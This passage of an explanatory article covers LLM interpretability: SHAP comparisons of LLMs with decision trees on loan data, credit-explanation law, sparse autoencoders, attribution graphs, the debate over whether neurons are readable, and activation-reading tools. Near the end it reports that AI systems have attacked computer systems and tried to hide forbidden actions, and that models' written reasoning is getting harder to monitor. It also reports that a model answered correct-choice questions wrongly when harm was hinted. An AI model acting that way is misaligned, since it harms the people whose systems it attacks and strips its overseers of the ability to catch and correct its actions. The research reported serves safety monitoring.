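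It is less clear how the theorem applies to prompts. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A token has many possible values, but they have no natural order, so "slightly more" of a word means nothing. In SPEX or ContextCite, a feature is either present or absent, so it can't change by a small amount. The warning applies most clearly to numbers in a prompt. If the prompt gives the applicant's income as 48,000 dollars, she can't infer from a high score for that number whether 49,000 would be better.

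Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. For the applicant, this means changing 48,000 to 49,000, asking the chatbot again, and repeating both versions often enough to average out the randomness. This takes a few dozen calls and no access to the model's parameters, but it answers only that one question, which someone has to think of first.

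## Does a language model weigh the same evidence as a conventional model on the same task?

Attribution is easiest to apply to an LLM when the prompt presents a table as text. If each line gives one named column and the answer is a single number, an analyst can compute SHAP values much as for a conventional loan-scoring model, filling in a missing income with values from other applicants. Two 2025 studies, by largely the same team, computed SHAP values for LLMs this way and compared them with those for gradient-boosted trees.

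### The same loans, explained with the same tool

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares decision trees with three open LLMs of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 396,000 loans that LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, made between 2007 and 2016. Each loan has 21 columns and a record of whether the borrower repaid. The researchers trained the trees on 80% of the loans using LightGBM, but gave the LLMs no training on the loans and no demonstrations. The prompt listed the columns and asked for the probability of repayment and then a brief explanation.

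The trees predicted repayment best. Their ROC-AUC, the probability that a random repaid loan gets a higher score than a random defaulted one, was 0.73, where guessing gives 0.50. Gemma-2-9B reached 0.67, Llama-3.1-8B 0.65 and Qwen-2.5-7B 0.61. Combining Gemma with the trees gave 0.70, worse than the trees alone, so Gemma's predictions probably contained little useful information beyond what was already in the trees' predictions.

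The researchers then calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. The table shows the importance of ten columns, measured as the average size of their SHAP values in percentage points. For example, the 6.2 for sub-grade means that this column moved the trees' predicted probability by about six percentage points on average.

| Column | Trees | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
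| Annual income | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Term (36 or 60 months) | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Interest rate | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Open accounts | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Share of credit limit used | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Loan amount | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Home ownership | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Grade (A to G) | 1.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

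AlMarri and colleagues report a strong overlap in the top columns, although their abstract says that the rankings diverge notably. Both descriptions are partly right. Gemma and the trees put 21 of the 41 untied pairs among the ten columns in the same order, which is no better than chance. But much of the disagreement comes from grade, which the trees rank last and every LLM ranks first. Without grade, 21 of the remaining 32 pairs agree.

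Grade is LendingClub's own risk rating, and sub-grade divides each letter into five steps. Trees that have learned to use the sub-grade gain little from the letter, whereas an LLM that has never seen the data may rely on the simpler rating. Together, the two columns are the most important for all four models. This is not strong evidence of shared financial judgement, because guessing that an A is safer than a G takes no knowledge of lending. The difference over the term of the loan is harder to dismiss. Term ranked third in importance for the trees but hardly affected the predictions of Gemma or Qwen.

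A higher interest rate raised the chance of repayment predicted by the trees but lowered the chance predicted by all three LLMs. A loan officer would expect the LLMs' result, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. The trees' result may come from correlated columns, because the rate depends heavily on the grade and may mean something different once the sub-grade is known. So the more accurate model can have a less plausible explanation, and an LLM that disagrees with the trees isn't necessarily wrong.

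### Three tasks and four language models

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) measured the agreement more systematically in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. They used the LendingClub loans again and added two tasks: predicting which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, and which of 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong would not have their licence renewed within a month. They tested Gemma and Qwen again, along with Mistral-7B and a smaller Llama with 3 billion parameters. This time they asked the models only for a probability.

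They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of column pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. They also checked whether each numerical column pushed the prediction in the same direction in both models.

| Task | ROC-AUC of the LLMs | Average $\tau$ with the trees | Same direction as the trees |
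|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.52–0.64 | 0.04 | 55% |
| Loan repayment | 0.59–0.67 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Licence renewal | 0.43–0.60 | −0.19 | 58% |

These numbers show hardly any agreement. The negative value for licences could easily be chance, since $\tau$ between two unrelated rankings of only 15 columns is often that far from zero, so it doesn't show that the LLMs used the evidence backwards. The same goes for the individual models, whose $\tau$ ranged from −0.35 to 0.28.

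Some of the disagreement may be because the LLMs couldn't do the task. Llama and Qwen scored 0.44 and 0.43 on licences, which is worse than guessing, although AlMarri and colleagues describe the predictions as consistently better than chance. On bankruptcy, where 3.9% of the companies failed, the best average precision (another measure of ranking quality) was 0.060, against 0.039 for guessing. We can infer little about what evidence a stronger LLM would use from small models that predict this poorly.

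The SHAP values are also rough estimates. To save computation, the researchers sampled only four orders of the columns and filled in missing values from five representative cases. For 21 columns, this took about 440 model calls per loan, or 110,000 for 250 loans. They acknowledge that other choices could change the SHAP values. Neither study reports how well two sets of trees trained on different samples of loans agree with each other, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is specific to LLMs.

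An analyst who uses SHAP on an LLM also needs to state exactly what the values explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that attribution scores for generated text have no meaning on their own, and shows that integrated gradients gives different results for the same prompt and answer depending on what the analyst wants to explain. In the two financial studies, SHAP explains the probability stated in the model's output, but not the paragraph of reasons that followed it in the LendingClub study.

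### Does the model know which way a column counts?

In both studies, the researchers also asked the LLMs directly whether each column would have a positive, negative or neutral impact. To check the answers in the three-task study, they calculated the correlation between each column's values and its SHAP values. They counted correlations above 0.1 as positive, those below −0.1 as negative, and the rest as neutral.

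Across all models and tasks, the LLMs' answers matched the SHAP values for 69 of 188 columns, or 37%, while guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. When the prompt also asked for a brief explanation, the answers matched for 78 columns, or 41%. Gemma had the highest average agreement, at 57%, and Qwen had the lowest, at 29%. Asking for an explanation was followed by lower agreement in four of the twelve combinations of model and task, although AlMarri and colleagues call the improvement consistent. The model had to write the explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have helped it reach the answer.

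In the LendingClub study, the LLMs' answers often matched the general trend. For example, all three answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but Gemma's SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its estimate of the likelihood of repayment.

It isn't clear that the question tests self-knowledge. The prompt names a column and asks what impact it will have on the classification task, so "positive" could mean that the column is useful. Even a model that understands the question as intended can answer from general knowledge about debt, without any access to how it processes a loan application. AlMarri and colleagues similarly suspect that words such as "cash" and "profit" in the column names shape the answers, and they suggest replacing the names with neutral labels. That would remove this influence, but a model without demonstrations would then have almost nothing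 to base its answer on.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

The trees learned from about 317,000 loans, and the LLMs were given none of them, so the two studies compare a trained model with a prompted one as much as they compare trees with LLMs. To separate the two effects, researchers could fine-tune an LLM on the loans, prompt a copy that has not been fine-tuned, and calculate SHAP values for both. AlMarri and colleagues tested only prompted models and left fine-tuning to future work.

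The fine-tuned and prompted copies are likely to differ, because fine-tuning rewards the use of anything that predicts the labels, including accidents of the dataset. For example, a model fine-tuned on the newsgroup posts from the LIME study could learn to rely on the header word "Posting". A model that is only prompted to decide whether a post is about Christianity or atheism is not given the labels, so it is less likely to rely on the header.

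Both models might classify nearly all the original posts correctly. If deleting only the headers then makes the fine-tuned model begin to fail but not the prompted one, the fine-tuned model must have relied more on the headers. The original test couldn't show this because the header and the subject of the post indicated the same answer.

If two models agree on last year's loans and disagree on this year's, they probably use the columns differently, but the disagreement doesn't show which columns are responsible, because unfamiliar data usually differs in many ways at once. The models might also use the same evidence with different cut-offs for approval, so it is better to compare their scores than their yes-or-no answers. The order and wording of the columns can also affect a prompted model's predictions.

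Deliberately strange inputs can also reveal what a model bases its answers on. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues, who removed so many words from the input that it no longer made sense to people, yet the models remained highly confident. The models' correct answers to the full questions had not revealed this behaviour.

### When the law requires reasons

When two models make the same decision for different reasons, the difference matters to a lender because the applicant may be entitled to the reasons. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require creditors to give specific and accurate reasons when they turn someone down, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The article reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said in a circular that creditors may not use complex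 algorithms if this prevents them from giving such reasons. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the Bureau said in a second circular the following year that creditors may not rely on the reasons listed on its sample forms if those reasons don't accurately describe the case.

The CFPB withdrew the first of these, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), in May 2025, along with many other documents interpreting the Act. It amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes described in Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) concern other subjects, such as indirect discrimination and deadlines for small-business lending. The withdrawal did not end the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

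In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use.

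Most of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 86, the right to an explanation. Read literally, that right already applies, although the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not. A rejected applicant would probably struggle to use the right before December 2027. Even after that, the Act will generally cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly.

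Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this may limit the article's practical effect, because the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, contains an equivalent right. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must go beyond a general description and enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

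A lender that uses an LLM can document the system's role fairly easily by keeping the prompt, the model version and the output, and recording whether an employee made the final decision. It can also test whether missed payments lowered the estimate by rerunning the application several times without them. For a table of 21 columns, it could calculate rough SHAP values in about seven minutes per applicant, assuming one second per call.

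It is harder to show that a short list of reasons is accurate and includes everything important. SHAP values depend on how the analyst fills in missing columns, and the model's own explanation may not match them. If the application is a page of prose, the lender also has to decide what counts as one reason. AlMarri and colleagues advise against using LLMs for credit decisions, or wherever someone needs a faithful explanation of how each column contributed, without further safeguards. They are more open to pilot projects that use an LLM as an additional signal alongside a conventional model.

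A lender could also have the LLM extract income, debts and missed payments from the documents and leave the decision to a readable scoring model. The reasons for a refusal would then come from the scoring model, and an employee could check the extracted facts against the application.

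## Can the inside of a model with billions of parameters be read part by part?

A lender that downloads an open LLM such as Llama-3.1-8B gets all 8 billion of its parameters. Its engineers can record every activation while the model processes a loan application, switch off any part of the network and run it again. SHAP and ContextCite need only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the full access to try to find out what each part of a network computes and how the parts together produce an answer.

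### Why known weights are hard to read

In the lender's decision trees, a split such as "income above 40,000 dollars" means the same thing for every applicant. Most of an LLM's parameters are weights, unlabelled numbers that the network multiplies values by before adding the results together. One weight might set how strongly neuron 2,760 in layer 28 responds to the 517th number in the residual stream, and nobody decided what that neuron or that number stands for. Reading 8 billion weights at one per second would take about 250 years, and although a computer can read them much faster, they would still have no labels.

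The obvious parts to name are the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. In many current models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, which pushes negative numbers towards zero, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $a$ is its activation and $w$ is a fixed vector. Because $a$ can be positive or negative, the neuron can add or subtract $w$. If a short description covered when each neuron is active and what its vector contributes, people could read the network somewhat like a computer program.

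Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call reading a model part by part an ambitious hope and explain the obstacles. Neurons are polysemantic, meaning one neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on the context. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, web requests and Korean text. Superposition, the leading explanation for such neurons, also makes the connections between them hard to interpret.

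### Superposition: more concepts than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent missed payments, cathedrals and snake venom. It could use the activations (1, 0) for missed payments, (−0.50, 0.87) for cathedrals and (−0.50, −0.87) for venom, which point in three evenly spaced directions. To detect a concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and sets negative results to zero.

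For a text about missed payments alone, the result is 1 for missed payments and −0.5, which is set to zero, for the other two. The neurons can represent all three concepts this way, but if a text mentions both missed payments and a cathedral, each gets 0.5 instead of 1. If it mentions all three, the activations cancel out and every result in the later layer is zero. The scheme works only because hardly any text combines these subjects. It also makes the first neuron hard to label, because its activation rises for missed payments and falls for both cathedrals and venom.

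A large network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons if the concepts can overlap. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the capacity of $n$ neurons as roughly $\exp(Cn)$ concepts, where $C$ depends on how much overlap is tolerable. Without overlap, the capacity is $n$. If $C$ were 0.01, a layer of 4,096 neurons would have room for about $6 \times 10^{17}$ concepts. This is a limit on how many concepts would fit, not a count of those a model has learned.

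Neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even without superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that many neurons respond to unrelated concepts from superposition, a hypothesis that could explain it. For example, a network could represent two concepts in two neurons as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the two directions don't overlap and there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

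If superposition does occur, an analyst who has found the right list of concepts still can't tell from the weights alone which connections matter. In the two-neuron example, a later layer that detects missed payments receives −0.5 whenever the text is about cathedrals, though the two are unrelated. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Even large weights can join concepts that never occur together. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many of the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, went unused across millions of tokens. The analyst therefore has to observe the model processing text as well.

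### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It rewrites the activations $x$ at one place in the model as a sum of a few directions $d_i$, called features, chosen from a very long list:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current token, and $e_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$ are all learned. With every $d_i$ scaled to length one, training minimises the average of

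$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises each feature in use in proportion to its strength, so the SAE does best when a few features account for most of $x$. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer features in use and worse reconstructions. The penalty also lowers the strengths slightly. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the text is about missed payments alone, the SAE minimises $(1-f)^2 + 0.2f$ and gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

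Features have no names either, so someone has to read the passages where a feature is strongest and guess what they have in common. With millions of features, researchers leave this to an LLM. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure for neurons in 2023. GPT-4 received passages with a neuron's activation marked on each token and wrote a one-line description. A second copy of GPT-4 received only the description and predicted the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and most descriptions scored poorly.

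SAE features looked much better. In 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model began describing itself as the bridge. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. But about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. Up to 35% of the variance in the activations also remained unexplained, and the list of features was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

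The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to capture has a large effect on the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that if researchers replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their 16-million-feature SAE reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Bushnaq added that papers tend to make the damage look smaller because they report it on a linear scale. Late in training, even a small reduction in prediction error takes a huge amount of compute, so a small increase in error is equivalent to losing much of the training compute.

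High interpretability scores for features can also be misleading. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, produce features that score well on common measures too. Some structure in the features may therefore come from the text rather than from anything the model learned to compute.

### Attribution graphs: following one answer through the layers

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which they train to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, rather than reproduce the input, using a sparse list of features. Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

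Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) turned this into a way to trace a single answer, in *Circuit Tracing*. The steps are roughly these:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record everything.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder. Add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as separate error terms, so that the output is exactly the original one.
3. Hold the attention weights fixed at their recorded values. Between one set of features and the next, the calculation now consists only of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding.
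4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. In the simplest case its size is $f_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$, the strength of feature $s$ times the match between the direction it adds and the direction that feature $t$ responds to.
5. Delete the features and arrows that contribute little to the output.
6. Group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the story by changing those features in the original model.

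The result is an attribution graph. The weights on the arrows into a feature add up to its input, apart from constants, much as Shapley values add up to a model's score. Unlike Shapley values, the graph also covers the steps between the prompt and the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". A weaker arrow runs straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model also relies partly on a direct association. When the researchers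 replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step influences the answer. SHAP could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not that the model went through Texas.

The method gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. A page about a loan applicant has several hundred words. The transcoder also copies the model imperfectly. In Anthropic's tests on a smaller research model, the version without error terms picked the same next token as the original only about half the time.

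Because the graph holds attention fixed, it can't show why the model attended to one word over another, which is sometimes the full explanation of the model's behaviour. The November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes such a case, with the warning to treat it like a preliminary result shared at a lab meeting. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two answer choices, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, it got only 62 right (48.1%).

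In the attention heads involved, harm features in the keys interacted with refusal features in the queries to lower attention to the correct choice. A single refusal feature produced most of the query-side effect, and suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93%. So researchers can sometimes trace a strange behaviour to one component out of millions, at least for a simple task with a right answer and an obvious trigger.

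### Google DeepMind stops betting on SAEs

Several groups hoped SAEs would eventually give a nearly complete list of what a model represents, which safety teams could search for dangerous concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on the method. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, discussed that period in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He described having fairly mediocre measures to improve and little idea whether the improvements were useful, and he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

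The team then tested SAEs on a practical task, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples, much like the lender's simplest scoring model. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts, where classifiers built from a few SAE features did noticeably worse. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

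This was only one task, and SAEs were at a disadvantage because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. SAEs should compare better when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues found them fairly helpful for spotting accidental patterns in poor datasets, the same kind of fault that LIME revealed in the newsgroup posts. But they had also expected features that represent real concepts to carry over better to unfamiliar prompts, and the features did not. The team gave SAE research a lower priority.

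In December 2025, the team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI. It chooses problems where it has an advantage over other researchers and measures progress by experiment. SAEs remained one tool among others. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them valuable and presented a new type that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

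### Were the neurons readable all along?

SAEs, transcoders and their many variants are all based on the assumption that the neurons themselves are too tangled to study. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish this view, but in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he says it was a mistake. He now thinks researchers can mostly study neurons directly, without first training a second network.

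Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audits count the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

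The 2023 figures he cites are far lower. Anthropic's researchers gave neurons in a one-layer model interpretability scores out of 14, and the median score was 0. In OpenAI's labelling project, which Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

Much of his argument is about why neurons had looked mixed. He gives several causes:

- **Growth into related territory.** Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final list of triggers would think it arbitrary.
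- **Poor tools.** A neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to have unrelated jobs. Many of these turned out to be places where the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it only considered the words before.
- **Faults in the first models.** Almost no neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were.

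Cammarata also revisits the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought this stored the feature where later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination and that he knows of no other published example. He argues that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would predict.

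The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. The models are different, the 2023 labels came from a much weaker LLM, and a correlation score is a stricter test than a judgement about whether a neuron has one main job. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the 90% figure, because a neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles. Cammarata acknowledges much of this. The percentage depends on how weak an activation must be before analysts ignore it and on what they count as "one thing", and he advises against treating it as precise. For example, the weak activations of the *Titanic* neuron extend to other voyages and to steam engines.

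Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is easier to assess. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect, although some really were polysemantic. By Bushnaq's argument, the 2.9% increase may matter more than it seems to.

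They also updated automated labelling. LLM agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a second model used to judge whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could have repaired.

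A label that describes only what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the writer of the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds the same word, "John", although its inputs alone make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron, one that represents unrelated concepts. An earlier automated label based on those inputs doesn't mention the name. In this study, done on a fellowship at Anthropic, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

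### Readable neurons and understood models

The essay drew immediate objections. Google DeepMind's Nanda said that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises further replies from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Potts had previously defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that it had already led to improvements in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

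Hilton's number is hard to check because there is no agreed unit for how much of a model people understand. It is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person can know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together led to one answer. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

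In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group called inneratom-ai (2026) has since measured how many of its most active neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token to stop its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose with size in all four families of ordinary, "dense" models, which have no router.

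| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At 286,000 neurons per token, a 300-token answer involves about 86 million activations. Nobody can read that many labels, even if each is correct. Cammarata proposes having AI agents run the experiments, but someone would still need a way to summarise the results and check the summary.

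For the model that Goodfire studied, inneratom-ai also report a less favourable figure. Goodfire left untouched one expert that handles every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%. None of this tests whether each neuron has only one job, and inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study for that.

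The evidence also comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks it reasonable to expect that at least some of Goodfire's methods will work on the leading companies' private models, but nobody outside those companies can know. testingthewaters also notes that much of the original reason for this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in those situations, and a 2.9% average rise in loss could hide a large effect on a few rare prompts.

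### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had tried for longer than most to break models down completely into their parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey justifies the change mainly by what safety teams need now.

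One reason to inspect a model's internals is that reading its outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did in a particular incident, and they can often find out without cataloguing every feature.

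The team also studies models at levels of abstraction other than neurons and features. Tools that translate activations into text, such as those in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), have proved more tractable than full decomposition. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

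## Can internal activity be translated into plain language?

The lender's decision trees can output only a score, so they can't describe their own splits in words. An LLM reads and writes text, and researchers can train one to take another model's activations as input and describe what they represent. An analyst could record one activation as an open model finishes reading the page about the applicant, give it to the trained LLM, and get back a paragraph that mentions missed payments and a steady job. Unlike SAE features, the paragraph needs no further labelling. But it can be wrong, and the analyst has no list of what the activation really represents to check it against.

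### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is an LLM that answers questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Anthropic presented work on them in December 2025. Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know. For example, in a dataset by Pan and colleagues, a user asks the model to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The researchers therefore know roughly what the activations before that response should represent, so they can write a question about it and the correct answer.

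Oracles can't be trained directly on the most interesting questions, because the answers aren't known. For example, nobody can label activations by whether the model privately suspected it was being tested, so researchers have to hope that an oracle trained on easier questions also answers this one correctly. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles to compare with their own method, simple rewording of the questions shifted the scores by about 10% either way. They asked one oracle about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

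### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a method called the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates an activation into text and then translates the text back into an activation. If the second activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. The method needs neither questions nor known answers.

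Both translators begin as copies of the model under study, the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in the place where one token's vector would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor, which sees only this text, has the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final linear step that outputs a vector. Training tries to minimise

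$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is an activation rescaled to length one, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Each round of training goes roughly like this:

1. Run the target model on ordinary text and record a batch of activations from one layer.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
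3. Have the reconstructor turn every description into a vector, and measure the squared error.
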